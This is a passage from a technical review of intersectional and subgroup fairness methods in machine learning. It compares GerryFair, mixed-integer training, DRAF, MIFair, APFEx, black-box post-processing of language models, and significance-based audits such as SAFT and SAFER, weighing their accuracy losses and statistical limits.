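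On Communities and Crime, every run started with the unconstrained classifier, whatever its limit γ on the fairness violation. The runs followed the same path while the violation stayed above their limits, because the auditor was penalising the same groups. Error jumped at first. The runs with limits of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009 soon reached their limits and then hovered around them, as the learner reduced its error until the auditor found a new violation and pushed it back. With a limit of 0.022, only slightly stricter than no constraint, the first penalties drove the violation far below the limit. That run then took a long time to drift back to a classifier much like the one it started with.

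The algorithm did not converge on the Adult data set. After about 180,000 rounds, the error was still oscillating and the violation was very noisy, especially for small γ. The chosen γ had no clear relationship to the resulting error. The algorithm also converged less well on Student than on the first two data sets.

Kearns and colleagues could still draw trade-off curves for Adult and Student, because the curves use the models from every round. They reasonably describe the algorithm as a useful search tool even when it does not converge. On Communities and Crime, a user can set γ to 0.005 and expect a classifier near that limit, but on Adult, setting γ does little more than generate varied candidates, which the user has to measure and choose from. Without convergence, there is also no reason to think the curve is close to the best possible one, so the loss of accuracy on Adult could be smaller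 than the curve shows.

They blamed the failure on the regressions that replace exact solvers. Another possible cause is that fictitious play itself converges slowly, and the case for this has since become stronger. In 2018, Kearns and colleagues could cite a conjecture that fictitious play converges quickly under fairly general conditions. Samuel Karlin had proposed in 1959 that its distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so halving the distance takes four times as many rounds. Mathematicians refuted a strong version of this conjecture in 2014, but their counterexample depended on an adversary choosing between equally good moves.

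Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, closed that loophole with a game in which each player has ten choices and no ties occur after the first step. In that game, halving the distance takes eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that there is no limit to how slow the polynomial convergence can be. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they built a game in which the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(1/k), and they checked the construction in the proof assistant Lean. With k = 8, each player has 76 choices and halving the distance eventually takes 256 times as many rounds.

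These are specially constructed games, and nobody has shown that the game on Adult resembles them. The proofs mean only that users can't count on other data sets to give the fast convergence seen on Communities and Crime and Law School. Kearns and colleagues could have distinguished between the two explanations by running their polynomial-time algorithm instead of fictitious play, or by replacing the regressions on a small problem. They listed the first as future work.

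### New cases and richer models

One of the two other items on that list was to try richer classifiers while keeping the subgroups simple. All the reported losses come from comparing a linear classifier with a fairer linear classifier, and a linear rule has limited freedom to correct one group's rates without changing another's. Kearns and colleagues conjectured that more flexible models would give better trade-offs. This is plausible, but a flexible model may also have a lower error before the fairness constraints are applied, so the loss could be larger or smaller. Algowatch Project's *GerryFair* code would allow this experiment, since according to its documentation it accepts any binary classifier from scikit-learn, a standard Python library.

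The other item was to measure the curves on data that the algorithm had not trained on. Training-set figures make a model look better than it is, and the curve adds to this bias by keeping the best of thousands of candidates as judged on the same records. Student has 30 features and only 396 people, so a classifier can fit a good deal of chance variation. The true loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller than reported, because the unconstrained classifier also overfits, perhaps more than the constrained one. The fairness violations are more worrying, because a classifier that meets a limit exactly on 396 or 2,000 records can easily exceed it on the next 2,000.

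Kearns and colleagues pointed to general bounds on how far violations in a sample can differ from those in the population, and expected the differences in real data to be much smaller than these worst-case bounds. The bound in the original paper grows with the combined VC dimension of the classifiers and the subgroups, which is 142 for linear rules over 122 features and 18 attributes. With 1,994 records, and leaving out constant factors, the bound is about 0.7, while the violations are between zero and 0.026. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful at this sample size, and only held-out data, which Yang and colleagues and Němeček and colleagues later used, can show whether the fairness holds on new data.

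## Later comparisons on larger data sets and with newer algorithms

Several held-out comparisons have appeared since 2025. They train a classifier on some of the records and test it on the rest, so they can show whether fairness carries over to new people and how much it reduces accuracy. They use more records than the first experiments did, and most replace the regressions in GerryFair with another way of finding or penalising unfairly treated groups.

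### Exact training on five Census tasks

The 2026 experiments by Němeček and colleagues covered by far the most groups. They used the same five Californian Census tasks as in their audit experiment. For each run they drew 20,000 people at random, trained a linear classifier on half and tested it on the other half. They repeated this on five random samples.

The fairness limit on false positives was γ = 0.01 on four of the tasks. In a test set of 10,000 people, this allows a group to have up to 100 more or 100 fewer false positives than it would have at the overall rate. On ACS Mobility, the unconstrained classifier already met this limit, so subgroup fairness at γ = 0.01 across more than eleven million groups required no loss of accuracy. The limit for that task had to be tightened to 0.005.

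They compared six classifiers on each task: one with no fairness constraint, one from GerryFair, and four from their own mixed-integer method with lazy constraints. Two of their own classifiers protected groups defined by conjunctions, and the other two protected groups defined by linear thresholds.

The fair classifiers had "only a modest drop in accuracy" compared with the unconstrained one, and on some tasks the drop was negligible. Němeček and colleagues plotted the accuracies without printing the values, so the exact drop in percentage points can't be given. As expected, protecting groups defined by conjunctions reduced accuracy less than protecting the wider family of threshold groups.

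The number of groups that needed a constraint, never more than 47 in a run, had little to do with the size of the family:

| Task | Conjunctions in the family | Average number constrained | Average number of threshold groups constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 1,229 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| ACS Travel Time | 47,339 | 5.0 | 10.7 |
| ACS Mobility | 11,567,699 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| ACS Employment | 18,381,599 | 22.5 | 15.9 |
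| ACS Public Coverage | 56,008,799 | 9.9 | 13.9 |

The solver added more than twice as many conjunction constraints on ACS Employment as on ACS Public Coverage, although the Employment family is a third of the size. On ACS Mobility the average is below one, so in some runs the solver added none. This supports the theoretical point that accuracy depends on which constraints bind, and that listing millions more groups need not reduce it further. The loss can still be large, since a single binding constraint can reduce accuracy a lot if the true outcomes differ widely between groups.

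There are two reasons for caution about the accuracy comparison. First, the solver minimises balanced error, which gives more weight to mistakes on the rarer class, so even the unconstrained classifier was not trained to maximise the share of correct labels. The difference in accuracy between it and a fair classifier therefore only approximates the accuracy lost to fairness constraints. Second, every run had a four-hour limit. If the solver had not found the best unconstrained classifier by then, the true loss is larger than the measured one.

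Some smaller tests also support the main result. Adding a penalty for using many features set 54% of the classifier's coefficients to zero when the constraints covered conjunctions, and 76% when they covered threshold groups, mostly with similar accuracy, so the fair classifiers could also be relatively simple. In a preliminary run with a single random seed, a classifier consisting of one conjunction performed better with fairness constraints than without them. Němeček and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped it generalise, which is possible, but one seed is too little evidence to rely on.

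### Whether the limit held on new people

On the test data, the classifiers that protected conjunctions usually slightly exceeded the limit they had met in training, but their disparity mostly stayed under 1.5 times that limit and well below the unconstrained classifier's. At 1.5 times a γ of 0.01, the worst-treated group can have up to 150 more or fewer false positives per 10,000 people in the data than the overall rate would give it. If the group's truly negative members are 5% of the data, its false positive rate can differ from the overall rate by up to 30 percentage points, compared with 20 at the limit.

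The classifiers that protected threshold groups usually met the limit on the test data too. Němeček and colleagues measured every classifier's violations over conjunctions only, so these classifiers had trained under a stricter requirement than the one they were tested on. This gave them a safety margin but made them somewhat less accurate. Training on conjunctions with a smaller γ might have the same effect, but Němeček and colleagues did not try it.

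GerryFair did worse overall. The most direct comparison is with the classifiers that protected threshold groups, because GerryFair uses the same family of groups. These classifiers often matched or exceeded GerryFair's accuracy and limited violations more reliably. The difference was clearest on ACS Public Coverage, where GerryFair had lower accuracy and also exceeded the violation limit on its own training data.

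Part of this gap may arise because Němeček and colleagues stopped GerryFair after 2,880 rounds. They chose that number to match the solver's four hours, expecting each round to take five seconds. Many runs took almost twice as long as planned, so GerryFair was not short of time compared with the solver. But most runs in the 2018 experiments on Communities and Crime needed about 8,000 rounds to roughly converge, so GerryFair might have done better with more rounds. The newer program still looks like the better choice for a linear classifier and 10,000 records.

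The experiment did not include a method that enforces fairness on single attributes. It therefore can't show how much of the modest drop in accuracy comes from protecting intersections and how much would have come anyway from protecting women, older people or ethnic minorities as whole groups.

### One adversary for many groups

Kim and colleagues did include a single-attribute method. Their algorithm, DRAF, uses adversarial training, which trains a second model, the adversary, to predict people's group membership from the classifier's scores. The classifier is trained to make accurate predictions while its scores reveal as little as possible about group membership to the adversary. If the scores contain no information about group membership, every group has the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same selection rate at any threshold.

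DRAF trains a single adversary for all protected groups, because training one for each quickly becomes too slow as the number of groups grows. The adversary learns to predict a weighted combination of group memberships, while adjusting the weights to make the prediction easier. On one data set, almost all the weight ended up on a single group, so the adversary behaved much like an auditor that finds the worst-treated group. Going from 16 to 16,384 subgroups increased the running time by only 27%.

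The designer chooses which sets of people to protect. Each is a union of complete attribute combinations, so "all women" is the union of every combination that includes "female". Kim and colleagues protected all groups defined by one attribute or by a pair, plus every complete combination above a minimum size. They tested DRAF on four data sets, with five random splits each:

| Data set | Records | Complete combinations present | Combinations with at most 1% of the records |
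|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 16 | 2 |
| Dutch (census data on occupation) | 60,420 | 4 | 0 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 3,365 | 24 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 1,180 | 1,175 |

The main criterion was equal selection rates. One rival method penalised gaps on single attributes. Another, a new version of GerryFair, penalised the largest violation among complete combinations of attributes. Kim and colleagues wrote this version because the public GerryFair code only handles error rates.

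On Adult and Dutch, all three methods had about the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The single-attribute method was slightly ahead on Adult, which Kim and colleagues attribute to differences between training and test data. On CivilComments, the single-attribute method did worse than the other two at equalising rates across subgroups. On Communities and Crime, DRAF beat it on both single-attribute and subgroup fairness. DRAF also beat the new GerryFair on single-attribute fairness, though Kim and colleagues do not claim an advantage over GerryFair on subgroup fairness.

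Protecting single attributes was nearly enough with a handful of large groups, but clearly not with 18 attributes. This comparison is better controlled than the 2018 one, where single-attribute training did well on Law School and badly elsewhere, because all three methods here trained the same kind of small neural network. The result for GerryFair is less general because the rewritten version protects only complete combinations of attributes, whereas the original's threshold rules also cover groups such as "all women". The rewritten version's weakness on single attributes may therefore come from the rewriting.

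A further test supports including single-attribute groups explicitly. When Kim and colleagues removed them from DRAF's list, single-attribute fairness could get worse even where subgroup fairness held. On the Adult data set, adding pairs of attributes to the list improved fairness for pairs without making the other kinds of fairness worse.

Most of these results appear only as curves, but Kim and colleagues give exact figures for a version of DRAF that equalises both true and false positive rates on Adult. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 80.4%. The largest gap in false positive rates, weighted by the group's share of truly negative people, fell from 0.0284 to 0.0004, and the matching figure for true positive rates fell from 0.0565 to 0.0056. FairICP, another adversarial method, had the same accuracy but left larger gaps of 0.0043 and 0.0154 respectively. Labelling everyone in Adult as lower-income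 is about 76% accurate, so the five-point loss removes more than half of the unconstrained classifier's advantage over that rule.

Enforcing fairness on one attribute can lower accuracy just as much. In a five-class version of Communities and Crime with a single yes-or-no attribute, DRAF reduced the largest gap from 0.108 to 0.054, but accuracy fell from 45.7% to 38.0%. An earlier method had a similar gap and was slightly less accurate, at 36.5%.

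### How large reductions in unfairness can mislead

Some recent studies report that unfairness almost disappeared. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty based on mutual information, which measures how much a person's group reveals about the prediction they receive and is zero only if the two are independent. The method estimates mutual information by counting groups and predictions in each batch of training data, so it needs no adversary and works with any number of groups or classes.

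Monnier and colleagues report their largest loss of accuracy on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The task was to predict whether someone has blond, brown or black hair while equalising predictions across four groups, defined by sex and by whether the photograph is labelled "chubby". With the strongest penalty, mutual information fell by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%. They do not specify whether the 9.1% is in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy. Weaker penalties reduced accuracy less and still removed much of the unfairness.

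The 96% reduction in mutual information also overstates how much the gaps between groups shrank. When the gaps are small, mutual information is roughly proportional to their square, so leaving 4% of it leaves about 20% of the original gap (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Shrinking the gaps by about 80% is still a large improvement, but it isn't comparable with a 96% reduction in the violation γ.

Monnier and colleagues give more detail for Adult, divided into 20 groups by sex and race. They compared their method with an earlier one based on kernel density estimation, which replaces hard counts of selected people with smooth estimates that are easier to optimise. They measured unfairness by adding up the 20 groups' gaps from the overall selection rate.

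| Penalty, as a share of the maximum | MIFair: accuracy | MIFair: sum of gaps | Earlier method: accuracy | Earlier method: sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 1.10 | 84.6% | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 83.4% | 0.61 | 76.0% | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 82.7% | 0.54 | 67.6% | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 78.8% | 0.19 | 60.2% | 0.08 |

MIFair removed almost half of the unfairness with a loss of 1.2 points of accuracy, and 83% with a loss of 5.8 points. This fits the general pattern in which the first reductions in unfairness lower accuracy only a little and the last ones lower it a lot.

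The comparison is probably unfair to the earlier method, which does much worse than MIFair. At the two higher settings, the earlier method is less accurate than a classifier that gives everyone the lower income label, which would have no gaps at all, so it was most likely set up badly for the task. At least one other entry also looks wrong. With the penalty at 0.5, the earlier method has a mutual information of 0.32, far above the unconstrained 0.028, yet its gaps add up to only 0.02. These figures can't both describe the same predictions. The MIFair column still shows how MIFair itself performs, but it is weak evidence that MIFair beats other methods.

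Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025) make an even larger claim in *APFEx*. Their algorithm treats error and unfairness as separate objectives and switches between three ways of reducing them. It looks for a change to the model that improves every objective at once, gives more weight to an objective that is falling behind, or tries random weights if progress stalls. Their unfairness objective averages the gaps between all pairs of intersectional groups. They split each of five data sets into 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing, and repeated every experiment ten times.

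| Data set | Accuracy with no fairness objective | Accuracy with APFEx | Largest gaps with APFEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.3% | 76.1% | 0 |
| COMPAS | 65.1% | 54.2% | 0 |
| German Credit | 77.2% | 68.5% | 0 |
| Heart Disease | 82.2% | 57.6% | 0 |
| CelebA | 85.9% | 84.9% | 0.006 for true positives, 0.025 for selection |

The zeros that Mondal and colleagues describe as complete elimination of bias almost certainly result from giving everyone the same label. On COMPAS, one version of APFEx had 45.78% accuracy and another had 54.22%, which add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one version labelled everyone positive and the other labelled everyone negative. The same happened on Heart Disease, with 42.43% and 57.57%. On Adult, the accuracy of 76.1% is about what a classifier would get by predicting the lower income for everyone. On German Credit, every intersectional version had exactly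 68.5% accuracy in all ten runs. These four results show only that a classifier is fair if it gives everyone the same label, which was already known.

On CelebA, APFEx predicted whether people were smiling, with groups defined by gender and hair colour. It reduced the largest gaps from about 0.20 to 0.025 or less and lost only one percentage point of accuracy. The improvement may be larger, because the starting gaps appear to be for single attributes, and gaps between intersections of attributes are at least as large.

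Mondal and colleagues also tested methods that treat each attribute separately. On CelebA, one of these, M-MAMO, had 84.2% accuracy and gaps of 0.007 and 0.034, so protecting intersections lowered accuracy no more than protecting attributes one by one. On Adult, a method that penalised gaps in selection rates for just one attribute kept 82.7% accuracy. It reduced that attribute's gap in selection rates from 0.18 to 0.10 and its gap in true positive rates from 0.47 to 0.06. For most purposes, this classifier is much better than the one with no gaps and no predictive value.

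### Overlapping groups and closed language models

All the methods above change how a classifier trains. Someone who uses a commercial language model through an online interface can't do this, because the company doesn't release the model's weights. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) shows how to correct such a model from the outside, a technique called post-processing.

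One of their tests used CivilComments, a data set for detecting toxic comments. The groups were comments that mention Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism or Buddhism, and a comment could belong to several groups or to none. The criterion was equal false positive rates, so a harmless comment mentioning Islam, for example, should be as likely to be flagged as a harmless comment mentioning Christianity.

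Their method works in three steps:

1. Separate prompts ask the language model whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions each religion. The method records the probability of each possible answer.
2. A logistic regression adjusts these probabilities to fit a set of labelled examples.
3. A standard fairness algorithm, such as Agarwal and colleagues' exponentiated gradient method, uses the adjusted probabilities as inputs to train a small classifier, which makes the final decision.

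Because the language model estimates which religions a comment mentions, nobody has to label them when the system is in use. Xian and colleagues tested the method with the closed model GPT-4o and three open models, all now well behind the best available. Across five data sets, the corrected classifiers generally had better trade-offs than a mixture of the uncorrected classifier and a constant one. Results tended to improve with more capable language models, so newer ones would probably do better.

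Xian and colleagues reduce each trade-off curve to a single score based on the area under it. A score of zero means the method is no better than a constant classifier, and a score of one means perfect accuracy with perfect fairness. Because a high score can come from accuracy alone, they adjust the score to give more weight to the part of the curve where fairness violations are small. The score is useful for ranking methods, but it doesn't show how many points of accuracy a user would lose at a given tolerance for violations.

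Leaving out the predictions about religion and using only the toxicity predictions did no harm on CivilComments, but it made the results worse in most of the other tests. Five overlapping groups are very few by the standards of subgroup fairness. The method uses a separate question for each religion, and nobody has shown that it would work for thousands of combinations.

### Whether the worst-off groups gain

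In *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023), Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues examined whether Mittelstadt and colleagues' levelling-down objection also applies to intersectional methods. They proposed a measure that combines each group's absolute performance with its performance relative to the other groups, then used it to compare several popular training methods.

None of the methods improved on a simple baseline. The apparent gains under earlier measures of fairness came from making results worse for the best-off groups rather than improving them for the worst-off.

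The newer studies give little reason to think this has changed, mainly because they don't report enough to tell. Němeček and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, Monnier and colleagues and Mondal and colleagues all report gaps or violations, but don't list each group's rate before and after. If the constant classifiers on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Heart Disease give everyone the unfavourable label, they are pure cases of levelling down.

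Monnier and colleagues come closest to an answer. On Adult, they also calculated average accuracy with every group weighted equally, whatever its size. As the penalty increased, this average fell more slowly than ordinary accuracy, so small groups probably lost less than large ones. But the average still fell, and it can't show whether any particular group gained.

### Why the losses cannot be pooled

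It is tempting to combine these results into a single estimate of the cost of subgroup fairness. Three of the studies give exact accuracies on Adult, and at first sight they agree quite well:

| Study | Groups | Rates equalised | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 16 | True and false positive rates | 85.5% | 80.4% | 5.1 |
| Monnier and colleagues | 20 | Selection rates | 84.6% | 78.8% | 5.8 |
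| Mondal and colleagues | 4 | Selection and true positive rates | 83.3% | 76.1% | 7.2 |

The average loss is about six points, but it has no clear meaning. The classifier with the fewest groups has the largest loss, apparently because it gives everyone the same label. The other two equalise different rates, and success on one kind of fairness may not carry over to another. When Monnier and colleagues trained a classifier on Adult to be equally accurate for every group, gaps in selection rates hardly improved and gaps in true positive rates got worse.

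The measures of unfairness also weight small groups differently, so the same classifier can look almost perfectly fair in one study and clearly unfair in another. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the data and has a selection rate 20 points below the overall rate. When the gap is weighted by group size, the violation is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, well under the limit of 0.01. In Monnier and colleagues' sum of gaps, the group adds 0.2, as much as a group with the same gap that makes up half the population. Mondal and colleagues' measure, the largest difference between any two groups, would be at least 0.2.

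The studies also report results at different points on the trade-off curve. Němeček and colleagues fix a tolerance in advance and look for the most accurate classifier that meets it. The others mostly vary the strength of a penalty, so the accuracy loss they report depends on how strong they make it. In Monnier and colleagues' results on Adult, changing the penalty strength alone moves the loss from 1.2 to 5.8 points.

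The starting models range from linear rules to neural networks for images, and even on Adult their accuracy before any fairness constraint differs by more than two points, which is more than the entire accuracy loss in some of the experiments. The studies also tuned their models differently. Kim and colleagues chose the minimum group size for each data set by comparing trade-off curves on validation data, and kept the version of each model with the highest validation accuracy. Mondal and colleagues used one fixed weight between accuracy and fairness, which may be why their models so often gave everyone the same label. A different weight might have produced useful classifiers that lost less accuracy but had gaps above zero.

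## Small groups and sampling noise

Weighting a gap by group size makes studies hard to compare, and it also allows larger gaps for small groups. Kearns and colleagues chose the weighting because small groups contain too few people to give reliable estimates of their rates.

### How much the weighting allows

Suppose γ is 0.005 for false positives. If a group's truly negative members are 10% of the data, its false positive rate may be up to five percentage points above or below the overall rate. If they are 1% of the data, the permitted difference is 50 points. With an overall rate of 20%, a classifier could then falsely flag 70% of the group's truly negative members and still pass.

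Foulds and colleagues illustrate the effect with a classifier that selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The violation is 0.175 if the minority is half the population, 0.063 if it is a tenth, and 0.007 if it is a hundredth, even though the classifier selects its members at the same rate each time. On the Adult dataset, larger groups also tended to have larger violations, so a small minority would seldom decide whether a classifier passes. Foulds and colleagues accept that a utilitarian could defend this, because fairer treatment of a large group helps more people, but they object that minorities often suffer most from discrimination.

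Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness standard should be no lower for historically disadvantaged groups than for anyone else, a requirement they call minimal justice. Weighting groups by size violates this requirement whenever disadvantaged groups are small in the data, which is often the case because data sets tend to underrepresent them.

The weighting can also reward a developer for collecting less data. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for one group. If the group is 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer gathers more records until the group is 20% of the data and neither accuracy changes, the weighted gap rises to 0.14. Himmelreich and colleagues tested this by training models on growing shares of a small group's records. The weighted gap rose for every small group they examined on Adult and a bank data set. The pattern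 was less consistent on two other data sets.

### What a sample can guarantee

The statistical case for the weighting rests on a generalisation bound, which limits how far a violation in a sample of n people can be from the violation in the population. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, Kearns and colleagues prove that the error is at most about:

√( ((VC dimension of the classifiers + VC dimension of the groups) × log n + log(1/δ)) / n )

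δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. To keep the error below ε, the sample size has to grow roughly in proportion to the sum of the two VC dimensions, divided by ε². Halving the permitted error therefore requires about four times as many people. The bound covers all groups at once, so it still applies when an auditor picks the worst group after looking at the data.

But the bound covers only the gap weighted by the group's share of the data. If that weighted gap is accurate to within 0.005, the unweighted gap for a group with 1% of the data is accurate only to within 50 percentage points, so the guarantee provides almost no information about how the classifier treats that group.

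The weighting also loosens the limit for small groups more than sampling noise requires. Chance error in a rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a group a hundred times smaller has ten times the error, but the γ definition allows it a hundred times the gap. Multiplying each gap by the square root of the group's share would match the noise more closely and protect small groups better.

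### Noise and false alarms

Sampling noise is still a serious problem in small groups. If a group has 50 truly negative members and the classifier flags ten of them, the observed false positive rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 31%. Narrowing the margin of error from 11 points to two would take about 1,500 truly negative members.

Groups become small after very few splits. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) counted the people in each combination of attributes in the Adult dataset. The smallest group had 9,216 people when they split by gender alone, 963 when they added nationality, which had only two values, and five when they also added race.

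Testing more groups produces more false alarms. The family of conjunctions for ACS Income has 1,229 groups. If a classifier treated all of them identically and an auditor tested each at the usual 5% level, about 61 would appear to have a significant gap. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. But it also widens the margin of error, from 11 points to about 23 for the group with 50 negative cases, which makes real unfairness in small groups harder to detect.

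### SAFT, an audit that adapts to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed limit on gaps with a significance test. Its audit, SAFT, compares a group's selection rate with that of everyone outside the group and calculates a 95% interval for the difference. The audit reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

SAFT uses a standard normal approximation if there are at least 30 people in each of four categories: selected and rejected, inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a flat prior that treats all possible shares of the four categories as equally likely, and updates it with the observed counts. SAFT then draws many plausible sets of shares, calculates the gap for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results.

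The test also gives the minimum group size for an informative audit. If a classifier rejects half of all people, SAFT finds a disadvantage in a group of ten only when at least nine are rejected. If the classifier rejects 90% of people, a group must have at least 35 members for SAFT to find a disadvantage, even when all of them are rejected. An employer using such a classifier could reject all 30 applicants from a minority without triggering a finding. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the range where groups are too small for a finding a "no-power zone".

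Ferrara and colleagues compared SAFT with a fixed limit of ten percentage points on COMPAS and Adult, using 20 random splits of each. The fixed limit flagged some small groups whose intervals included zero. For one small group on COMPAS, the fixed limit's result changed from split to split, while SAFT consistently found no violation. On Adult, the fixed limit missed a gap in a large group that SAFT detected. When the researchers plotted each group's size-weighted gap, no single value of γ separated the significant gaps from the others.

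Significance still cannot replace γ, because a significant gap can be trivial. With 100,000 people on each side of the comparison, a difference of half a percentage point is statistically significant. A gap that fails the test may also be large and real. The Bayesian intervals depend on the prior, as Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge, and even a flat prior is a modelling choice.

### Who bears the burden of proof

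Each attribute that an auditor adds reveals finer differences in treatment, but it also leaves fewer people in each group, which makes those differences harder to confirm. Himmelreich and colleagues respond by setting a minimum level of performance for every group instead of requiring equality. They propose two tests: the optimist's test passes a model unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum, while the pessimist's test passes it only if the data show that every group is above the minimum.

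Both use a margin of 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n), where m is the group's observed accuracy and n is its size. The table shows the results for a minimum of 80%.

| Group size | Observed accuracy | Optimist's test | Pessimist's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | Fail | Fail |
| 20 | 65% | Pass | Fail |
| 20 | 90% | Pass | Fail |

For the two groups of 20, the result depends entirely on the test's starting assumption, even though accuracy is much higher for one group than for the other. SAFT assumes equal treatment unless the data show otherwise.

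The optimist's test can give developers a reason not to collect data that might reveal a problem. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect on 18 data sets and did not find it. Scores generally rose as they added records from the group that determined the result, apparently because the models improved. The pessimist's test rewards data collection more directly, but one tiny group can make a model fail. In one data set, the group that determined the result had a single member, and the formula gave a lower limit of −11% for its accuracy. Himmelreich and colleagues call their proposals illustrations and leave open how to correct for many overlapping groups.

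### Training against noise

A training method that reacts to chance gaps between groups can lose accuracy without making anything fairer. Suppose a classifier's true false positive rate is 20% in every group, but it flags 15 of one group's 50 negative members in the training data. A count at least this high occurs by chance about 6% of the time. To bring the rate in the sample down to 20%, the method has to stop flagging some members of the group, probably including some who are truly positive. If the change also removes a third of the group's false positives in the population, the group's true rate falls to about 13%, which creates a gap with the other groups, whose rate is still 20%.

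Weighting each group's gap by the group's size partly protects against fairness overfitting, because five extra false positives in a data set of 5,000 add only 0.001 to the violation. A method that weights every group's gap equally lacks this protection.

Overfitting can affect large groups too. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on CelebA and measured the gaps in true and false positive rates between men and women. Between training and test data, these gaps changed by more than ten times as much as classification error did.

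### How SAFER decides which gaps to penalise

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces SAFER, a method that applies SAFT's logic during training. It measures unfairness by significant excess, the distance between zero and the nearer end of the gap's 95% interval. A 15-point gap with an interval from 4 to 26 has an excess of 4 points, and a gap whose interval includes zero has an excess of zero. The overall score is the average excess across all groups. The main experiments apply this measure to true positive rates, comparing each group with everyone outside it.

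A neural network can't train on this score directly, because small changes to the model usually leave its yes-or-no decisions unchanged. SAFER therefore replaces each decision with a steep curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the 50% threshold. Using the predicted probabilities themselves would be misleading. If everyone in one group has a probability of 49% and everyone in another has 51%, the classifier rejects the whole first group and accepts the whole second, even though the probabilities differ by only two percentage points.

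SAFER then measures the evidence for each gap with a likelihood ratio. The statistic Λ (capital lambda) is twice the difference between two log-likelihoods, one that lets the group and everyone else have separate rates and one that gives them a common rate. Evidence at the 5% level corresponds to √Λ above 1.96, so the method sets a threshold for each gap:

threshold = 1.96 × gap / √Λ

Suppose a classifier accepts 85% of 5,000 truly positive people outside a group and 70% of those inside it. If the group has 50 truly positive members, √Λ is about 2.7 and the threshold is 11 points, so SAFER penalises the remaining four points of the 15-point gap. If the group has only 20, √Λ is about 1.7 and the threshold is 17 points, so the penalty is close to zero. The researchers call this thresholding the gate. During each update the program treats the threshold as fixed, so the network can't lower its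 penalty by making the evidence look weaker.

SAFER uses the likelihood ratio because the usual standard error can be zero when a tiny group's members all get the same decision, which makes the evidence look overwhelming. It also has a small ungated term, called the dense tail, which still penalizes gaps near their thresholds.

If every gap is well below its threshold, the gated penalty has almost no effect at the unconstrained optimum, and that effect shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. The researchers call this a safety property. At the settings they used, the penalty on a gap five points below its threshold has less than 1% of its full effect. The ungated term adds a small effect of its own. The safety property protects accuracy, but it does not help a small group with a real disadvantage that hasn't been proven.

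### What SAFER achieved

The experiments used five data sets:

| Data set | Outcome | Training records | Subgroups | Truly positive records divided by subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Earns over $50,000 | 4,522 | 228 | 4.9 |
| COMPAS | Reoffends within two years | 2,483 | 35 | 35.5 |
| German Credit | Good credit | 500 | 32 | 10.9 |
| Taiwan Credit | Defaults on a credit card | 15,000 | 285 | 11.6 |
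| ACS Coverage | Has public health insurance | 25,000 | 71 | 103.5 |

The last column understates the size of the groups. Each person belongs to either 7 or 15 overlapping groups, so the average group has several times as many truly positive members as the column shows.

The main alternatives to SAFER were a simple penalty on every group's squared gap and two versions of FAIRRET, an existing fairness penalty. All used the same neural network as SAFER. The table gives each method's lowest log loss on test data among settings that at least halved the average excess. Log loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and a model that gives every case a probability of 50% scores 0.693.

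| Data set | Average excess without a penalty, in points | With SAFER | Log loss: SAFER | Simple penalty | Better FAIRRET version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.427 |
| COMPAS | 12.9 | 5.1 | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
| German Credit | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.462 |
| ACS Coverage | 9.0 | 2.4 | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.524 |

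SAFER had the lowest log loss on every data set, though its lead on German Credit is within the margin of error. On COMPAS, the simple penalty didn't quite halve the excess as required, so SAFER's advantage there is slightly larger than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues' exponentiated gradient method and two other older methods mostly failed to halve the excess, but they did not all use the same network.

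Fairness still reduced predictive quality. In a smaller set of runs, the unconstrained network had a log loss of 0.334 on Adult, 0.613 on COMPAS and 0.531 on German Credit. Halving the excess therefore seems to have affected predictive quality noticeably on Adult and slightly on the other two. In another set of runs, SAFER's accuracy was 84.3% on Adult, 63.1% on COMPAS and 73.1% on German Credit. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* gives no matching accuracies for the unconstrained network, so the loss of accuracy in percentage points is unknown.

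The design of the comparison also favours SAFER, because SAFER trains on a close approximation of the score used to compare the methods. The researchers chose each method's best setting from its test results, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would on new data. They did not run GerryFair or mixed-integer training, so the results don't show whether SAFER beats methods built for much larger families of groups.

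### Whether the gate matters

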